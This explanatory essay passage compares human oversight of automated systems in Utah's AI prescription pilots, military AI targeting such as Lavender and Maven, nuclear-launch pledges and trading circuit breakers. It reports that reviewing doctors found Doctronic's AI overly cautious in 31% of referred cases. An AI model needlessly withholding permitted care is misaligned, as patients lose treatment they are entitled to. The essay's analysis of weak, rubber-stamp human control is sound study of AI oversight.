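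Utah has taken the opposite approach to California by allowing a company's software, in stages, to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A 2024 state law lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for the first medical pilot.

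A patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's software compares this information with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her condition. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It could originally renew about 190 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners such as apixaban. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the patient or her pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and the company initially charged $4 per renewal.

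Under the agreement, the state promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. The name on the prescription therefore no longer shows that someone with a licence at stake made the decision, though the agreement does keep this clinician out of a moral crumple zone, at least with the state regulator. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford nevertheless considers the contract murky on how far the company would answer for injuries.

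Doctronic must report to the Office every month, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The pilot also has a good fallback for now, because patients can go back to their own doctors.

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that no doctor has previously prescribed for the patient. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the pilot's review schedule, which the table compares with Doctronic's.

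| Physician's review | Doctronic: renewals, about 190 drugs | Nolla: new prescriptions, 8 acne creams and gels |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

The acne pilot has the larger sample, although a mistake with a blood thinner can do far more harm than one with an acne cream. Some press accounts describe Doctronic's phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review, for example, reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test than the 250 patients in the agreement.

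### What the first results show

Seven months in, Doctronic was still in the first phase, with doctors approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases.

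The 97% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, which could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information that the AI had gathered. Some of their agreement may be automation bias, given what the trials of erroneous advice found. A comparison with doctors who decided the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendation would be more reliable. The state has since started an independent review.

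If the 97% holds up in the third phase and the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month, neither doctor would have approved about 30 of them on the information available. A random sample of 5–10% would contain between one and three of these. That could be enough to reveal a problem over several months, but most of the patients concerned would already have their pills.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no serious safety incident had come to the state's attention after about three months. Doctronic used a published risk scale to analyse the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, and none of those it reported ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The Office also acknowledged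 that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

### Who speaks for the profession

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) justifies the refusal on the grounds that a doctor was still checking every renewal, and states that the board's role is advisory. The board had medical knowledge and some independence, but no authority to stop the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

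The protest had some effect. The Office set up a joint working group with the board, and the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of its prescriptions. The October pilots also have outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. These changes address independence, the weakest part of the original agreement.

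On 24 November the Office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session that would set permanent rules for clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Signing a batch of denials without reading them would not meet that definition. The draft also has a category for systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without such a review. The company behind such a system would be accountable as a healthcare provider is, and could not use the law as a defence against malpractice claims.

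## Military command: human approval of AI-selected targets

Utah's draft law would require a reviewer to look at the machine's output for an individual patient. An officer who approves an air strike usually has no such rule about how closely to look, and a strike can't be undone on appeal. Armed forces rely instead on a chain of command, in which each person gives orders to those below and answers for them to those above. The American and Israeli militaries both use software to help find targets, and both say that a person in this chain still decides what to attack.

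### How command controls force

Political leaders decide whether to fight and for what. Commanders turn those aims into orders and issue rules of engagement, which set out whom soldiers may attack, with which weapons and on whose approval. For a planned strike, intelligence analysts propose a target and assemble the evidence. A military lawyer advises whether the attack would be lawful, and the commander decides. The crew can still call off the strike if civilians might be hit, for example if a bus pulls up outside the building.

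The law of war applies to commanders whatever tools they use. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out their main duties: to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. No formula determines when harm is disproportionate, so the commander has to weigh the civilian deaths she expects against the military advantage. The lawyer only advises, so the responsibility is hers. She can also be criminally liable for her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and did nothing. That doctrine developed for human subordinates, whom a commander could train and punish, and who could refuse a plainly unlawful order.

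Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a case where the commander accepted responsibility but had the wrong information. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon, 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and their fire wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his own commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

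Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him that day. He opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story supports his point about responsibility better than his point about accuracy, since human judgement failed. It also shows that several confirmations may add little if everyone is watching the same ridge and expecting the enemy.

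### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

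The directive does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. If 30 missiles are flying towards a ship, its defensive guns have to fire before any sailor could approve each shot, so the captain exercises judgement in switching the guns on and knowing what they might hit by mistake. The directive exempts many such defences from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

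The directive also barely addresses software that only proposes targets. If an operator selects the target, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, and the weapon generally needs no senior review. The directive sets no minimum time for considering a machine's suggestion and does not require anyone to check it against independent evidence. An officer who approves targets from a list as fast as she can click may therefore comply with the directive, although she could still be breaking the law of war.

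There is no clear sign that the Pentagon changed this wording in 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the definitions, and in November Outlook India described the directive as established policy. But the department's priorities did change. Its January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, and the same month Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused.

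Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats it as close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that either one requires a thorough understanding of the system's limits, gained through testing and training. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, notes broad agreement on meaningful human control as a goal but much less on how to achieve it. The five conditions for institutional control make the phrase more concrete. An officer controls an attack if she can see the evidence, has the power to refuse, won't suffer for refusing, has time to think and can carry on the mission another way.

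These conditions are hard to meet when the enemy jams the radio link. A drone that must wait for approval cannot attack once jamming cuts it off, so an army that requires approval loses some attacks. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation reported by Outlook India, human operators directed the drone to the station, where its software appears to have picked out the propane tanks. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. The operators chose to attack a petrol station, and they are responsible for that whichever part of it the software aimed at.

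### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find traits associated with membership, such as changing phones often, and then checked everyone else for those traits. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

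The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the program right about 90% of the time, and received permission to use its lists widely. After that, an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. One said he had "zero added-value as a human". They also said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and often attacked these men at home because they were easier to find there.

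If the program was wrong about 10% of 37,000 people, it marked 3,700 by mistake. Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could review the whole list in less than three working days. At ten minutes a name, as in the hypothetical insurer's reviews, they would need 77 working days. The 3,700 is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The details of the sample behind the 10% are not public.

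Even a slower check of the target's sex would not have helped much. It could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not the kinds of error the officers mentioned, such as marking a policeman, a militant's relative or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. To catch those, the reviewer would have needed evidence from outside the program, a duty to examine it and much more than 20 seconds.

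According to the officers, more senior people made the important decisions before any name reached a reviewer. They accepted a one-in-ten error rate, chose the score above which a person counted as a militant, and set the number of civilian deaths allowed. Lowering the score threshold would immediately add thousands of names to the list. The reviewer had formal authority over each strike, but the people who set those numbers had most of the real authority. A prosecutor who charged only the reviewer would make him what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure he had little control over.

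The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. According to Outlook India, the army says an analyst finds each target, an officer with the right authority approves it, and a commander makes the final decision to attack.

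The army and the officers contradict each other on whether the program rated people. They disagree less directly on procedure, because the army was describing the steps its rules require and the officers were describing how long one of those steps took. The officers spoke anonymously and each saw only part of the operation, but they were admitting to conduct that reflects badly on them, and several told similar stories. The army's records could settle much of this by showing how long each approval took and how often reviewers rejected a name. If the program was wrong one time in ten and reviewers were catching its mistakes, they should have rejected about one name in ten.

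### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon set up Maven, its flagship AI project, in 2017. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, helping commands locate them and point analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens. Soldiers also use the wider Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, to choose a weapon for each target and send the target for approval.

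In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. She reported that with it, about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to strike a target. If all 20 people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The actual time would be shorter because only some of them would have the authority to approve a strike.

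The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. US commanders said their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. In March the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets with the help of Anthropic's Claude, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military's public statement about its AI tools confirmed none of these details.

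Even at one strike every 86 seconds, officers could have had longer than that to review each target, because military staffs prepare for the first day of a war over months or years and many officers work at the same time. The time pressure is probably greater later, when the prepared list runs out and analysts find new targets that may move within the hour.

In the usual American procedure, an analyst confirms what the software has marked, specialists build a file on the target and estimate the harm to civilians, a lawyer gives advice and a commander approves. The military's assurance that humans make the final decisions is consistent with this procedure, but it doesn't cover how long these steps took in Iran or how often anybody rejected one of Maven's suggestions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses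 told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. They were giving their opinion of such systems in general and did not present findings about a particular strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. Many people suspected AI had picked the target, because Maven was in use and the pace was fast.

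The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had instead found that American forces hit the school by mistake, using coordinates based on old intelligence that still listed the building as part of the Revolutionary Guards naval base next door. As the newspaper described them, the findings did not blame Maven or Claude. No inquiry appears to have publicly established that AI selected the school, ranked it as a target or cleared it for attack, and none appears to have ruled out that AI handled the old data at some point.

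If the preliminary findings are right, the mistake was in the target file before the war began. An officer with a recent satellite picture could have noticed it in a few minutes, since a wall had separated the school from the base for years. Military commands have made similar mistakes without AI. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for another building. The attack killed 42 people, and the military disciplined 16 personnel but charged none with a crime.

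AI could make this kind of mistake rarer or more common. Software could compare every target file with new images each night and flag the ones that no longer match, which a cell of 20 people could never do by hand. But if the software relies on the same outdated file and presents the school as a confirmed military building, the officer has less reason to check for herself, and automation bias makes her even less likely to do so. Even if AI had no part in Minab, the case matters for targeting with AI because the quality of an approval depends on the information behind it. A full inquiry would have to establish who was supposed to check the age of the data and how many other files that person had to check in the same week.

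### What auditors found in ten projects

Congress also gets some information about military AI from GAO's October report. The Department of War told GAO that it had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* says GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one selected project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

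The auditors asked how far the projects followed the six "tenets" for responsible AI that the department had set out in a 2021 memo. Most respondents had taken at least first steps, but KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in real operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously once it was in use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets.

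The six who had identified risks may simply have looked hardest, so their number is not necessarily bad news. The three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because without it a command would not learn that a system had begun to make more mistakes. Ten selected projects out of 378, some still at an early stage, can't show how common these problems are. The survey also covered how officials build and oversee projects, not how carefully an officer looks at a target.

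The office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, or one person for every 126 uses of AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. In 2022 the department listed 64 steps for putting responsible AI into practice, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to help different parts of the military solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the components surveyed said they had difficulties during that time that working together could have eased.

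GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, eight days after GAO published the report. The larger obstacle is that nobody has to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo and not a department instruction. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A project manager can easily see that her career depends more on following the secretary than on following tenets she hears about from an office of three people.

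### Why nuclear launch is different

Governments have been much more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (BusinessLIVE, 2024) reports that the official Chinese summary echoed this White House wording. The statement did not set up further talks or a way to check that either side complied.

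Congress passed its own version a month later. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president could revoke a directive alone but would need Congress to repeal this section. However, the section only states a policy and sets no penalty for ignoring it.

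A promise to require human approval for nuclear launches is easy to keep because launch decisions are extremely rare. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day. Automating target selection saves a great deal of work for an army that wants to strike at that pace. Automating a launch decision that may never come saves none, and requiring one more person to agree to a launch adds very little.

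Time explains less of the difference. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a president who receives a warning might have under ten minutes to decide. That is far longer than 20 seconds for a name on a list, but it's not much for a decision that could kill millions. A president can wait mainly because missile submarines would survive a first strike and could still retaliate. They are a fallback in the sense used here, because they let him refuse to act on a doubtful warning without leaving the country defenceless. Each government also has reason to want the other to be careful, since an accidental launch by either could destroy both. A conventional force, by contrast, may lose the battle if it slows down to check its targets.

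The promise is also narrower than it sounds, because a president who keeps the decision may still depend on AI for the warning. In 1983 Soviet satellites appeared to show five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. If a program had merged the satellite and radar data into a single warning marked "high confidence", he would have had the same authority but much less reason to doubt the warning. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for this problem by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as executing it.

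### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (he used the administration's term, "super intelligence"). He said they had also agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", so the understanding covers more than nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

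His descriptions differ on which decisions need a human. If humans must be involved in every military decision an AI makes, the understanding covers each target on a list. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, a president could order a war and let software choose and approve all 1,000 of the first day's targets without violating it. "Involved" also requires little, because the 20-second check that the Israeli officers described would count. Sky News Arabia similarly says that approval may become a formality if the officer lacks the time or independent information to review the system's recommendation.

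Bessent did not present a written text, define a major operation or describe a method of verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Compliance would be hard to verify even if both sides acted in good faith, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether a person or a program approved a target.

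Bessent did not mention nuclear launch when he described the understanding. According to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he mentioned nuclear weapons separately, as a discussion about containing their growth. Trump, Xi and Putin also declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but that declaration doesn't address who or what decides to start one. A nuclear launch would presumably count as a major military action, but neither Trump nor Xi is on record as renewing the clearer promise of 2024.

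| Statement | What a human must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Stay in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision | Binds only the United States, and a later president can replace it |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning systems, advice to leaders, verification |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Take "positive" action to carry out a president's decision | Penalties for ignoring it |
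| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Be "involved" in AI military decisions, or at least in major operations | Written text, definitions, verification, any mention of nuclear launch |

### Two more years in Geneva

While the presidents met in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were discussing rules for all countries. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members had talked about autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and a group of experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not decided whether the rules would be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

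He did not get one. The conference ended early on 21 November and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them, including the countries most likely to use these weapons, can block new rules.

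Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted at the UN in October in favor of negotiating an instrument. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, where no state has a veto, as governments did for landmines in 1997. But the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably not sign it.

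A treaty might also fail to cover the systems that militaries already use to choose targets. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Maven is not such a weapon, and neither is Lavender as the Israeli officers described it, because a person approves each strike. To cover them, governments would have to agree on what that person must know before approving a strike and how long they must have to decide.

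## Firms: automated trading and its automatic limits

Stock markets are probably the clearest working example of institutions that kept control after machines took over most operations. Stockbrokers long ago stopped approving each trade, because a program can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one. Instead, managers and regulators set limits in advance, and other programs enforce them. Armies that use targeting software, by contrast, still say a person approves each strike.

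Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2025), estimates that algorithms do about 85% of the trading in shares listed there and 94% of the trading in futures on the main share index. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.) The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), considers professional trading without algorithms to be an exception now. In the United States, high-frequency traders alone, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did just over half of share trading, according to an older estimate in WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*.

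EU law counts trading as algorithmic if a computer decides even the timing, price or size of an order. The category therefore includes sales where a fund manager decides to sell and leaves the details to a program, so these figures don't mean that machines choose most investments.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the federal futures regulator reconstructed the crash in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), an investor's blog post, reprints most of the report's summary.

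Prices were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program to sell them at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

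This rule caused trouble because volume can rise without any new buyers. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours in an earlier sale of this kind, when the company entered some orders by hand and used programs that considered price and time.

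High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold more than a few thousand, so at 2:41 they began selling too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FIA, the futures industry's association, explains that the exchange designed this "stop logic" to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

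The timing suggests that the pause helped, though one case can't prove it. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while prices were rising, finishing by about 2:51. The sale alone therefore does not explain the crash, which also depended on how few buyers there were. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some market participants doubted the official explanation for other reasons.

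The pause applied only to the E-Mini, and in the stock market automatic halts made things worse. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices fell too far, so that staff could check for bad data, and a significant number of firms then withdrew. This protected each firm but left some shares with almost no buyers. The only remaining offers were "stub quotes" of a penny or $100,000, which dealers posted to meet a duty to quote prices and never expected anyone to accept. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 values. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator agreed to cancel them all.

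A market-wide halt already existed, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9% at its worst.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it installed software incorrectly. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

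Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter without retesting Power Peg, which would then send orders indefinitely if switched on.

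In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace the old Power Peg code on all eight servers, and it reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

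After trading opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly but the eighth activated Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account also collected unmatched trades from other sources.

That account had a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display limits, sound an alarm or block orders, so it helped only if the person watching knew the limit and could act on it. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, made up of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. If these had built up at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Only a program that rejected further orders could have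 enforced the limit at that speed.

In one attempt to fix the problem, the technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. While the technicians looked for the cause, the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses, even if nobody understood the fault.

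Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to absorb nearly all the losses, and it merged with a rival the next year. Knight paid a $12 million fine to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC 2013), far less than the error had already cost it.

### People set the limits, machines apply them

The SEC had adopted that rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to set credit or capital limits in advance for each customer and for itself, and to have systems that reject orders that would exceed them. Those systems must also reject orders whose price or size looks mistaken and orders that seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit.

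Every year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. This gives one identifiable person a reason to ask questions, but Knight's case shows that certification may add little. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. Knight's initial assessment had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

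Exchanges also set limits. Since 2013, US markets have used price bands for individual shares and lower thresholds than before for halting the whole market.

| Limit | Who sets it | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits under rule 15c3-5 | The broker | An order that looks mistaken or would exceed a credit or capital limit | The broker's system rejects the order |
| Stop logic | The futures exchange | Stop-loss orders that would push the price too far at once | A short pause, five seconds in 2010 |
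| Price bands | Exchanges, with SEC approval | Quotes stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of the band, which for most large companies is 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes | A five-minute pause in that share |
| Market-wide halt | Exchanges, with SEC approval | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes for the first two if reached before 3:25 p.m.; the rest of the day for 20% |

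For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody can normally buy or sell them below $95 or above $105. If the S&P 500 closes at 6,000 one day and falls to 5,580 the next, trading stops. Neither rule requires anyone to know what a company is worth, because each only compares the current price with an earlier one. People set the 5% and 7% limits months or years ahead, when they had time to argue about them, and a computer can apply them in the middle of a crash.

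Under these limits, people decide how far the programs may go before they must stop, rather than approving each trade as a human in the loop would. The cost is modest compared with Knight's loss. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* cites SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year complying with the market access rule, plus about $20,500 on hardware and software.

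### How the limits have performed

The market-wide halt got its main test in March 2020, as covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On three of those days the index closed even lower. Investors were reacting to real news and a pause could only give them time to think, so the further falls don't show that the halts failed. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a joint advisory committee on the 2010 crash had thought the five-second pause worked well but could be too short after major news.

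Price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Pauses and delayed openings in some of those shares made the funds difficult to price, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. As in 2010, halts that were individually reasonable interfered with each other.

A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between a limit and a warning. A London trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest set off pop-up warnings that the trader could dismiss without reading them all. That $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply across Europe, especially in the Nordic countries. British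 regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

After that crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how European firms control orders before sending them. ESMA found that most firms had such controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, also listed insufficient controls among its examination findings in 2021, a decade after the market access rule took effect. Many firms therefore have limits, but fewer have ones that work under pressure. Having several layers of limits partly makes up for this, since an exchange can halt an extreme price move even when a broker has failed to stop the order behind it.

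### What regulators expect of AI traders

A rule that rejects orders above a certain size works equally well whether a simple formula or a neural network produced the order. Regulators in Australia and the EU have so far mostly built on such controls instead of replacing them. ASIC's existing rules for share trading require firms to have a "kill switch" that immediately suspends their automated trading, and ASIC can order a firm to stop. In August 2025 it proposed replacing its older futures rules with similar requirements by 31 March 2026. In *Consultation Paper 386* (2025), the Law Council of Australia objected to some of the proposals, including one on real-time monitoring, because of the compliance burden and possible harm to competition and market resilience.

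ASIC is particularly concerned about herding, in which several AI systems react to the same event in the same way. Suppose 100 firms are each allowed to sell up to $50 million of shares in a few minutes, and their models all sell the maximum. Together they would sell $5 billion, more than the fund's entire sale in 2010. No firm would exceed its limit, so only a market-wide halt would stop the selling.

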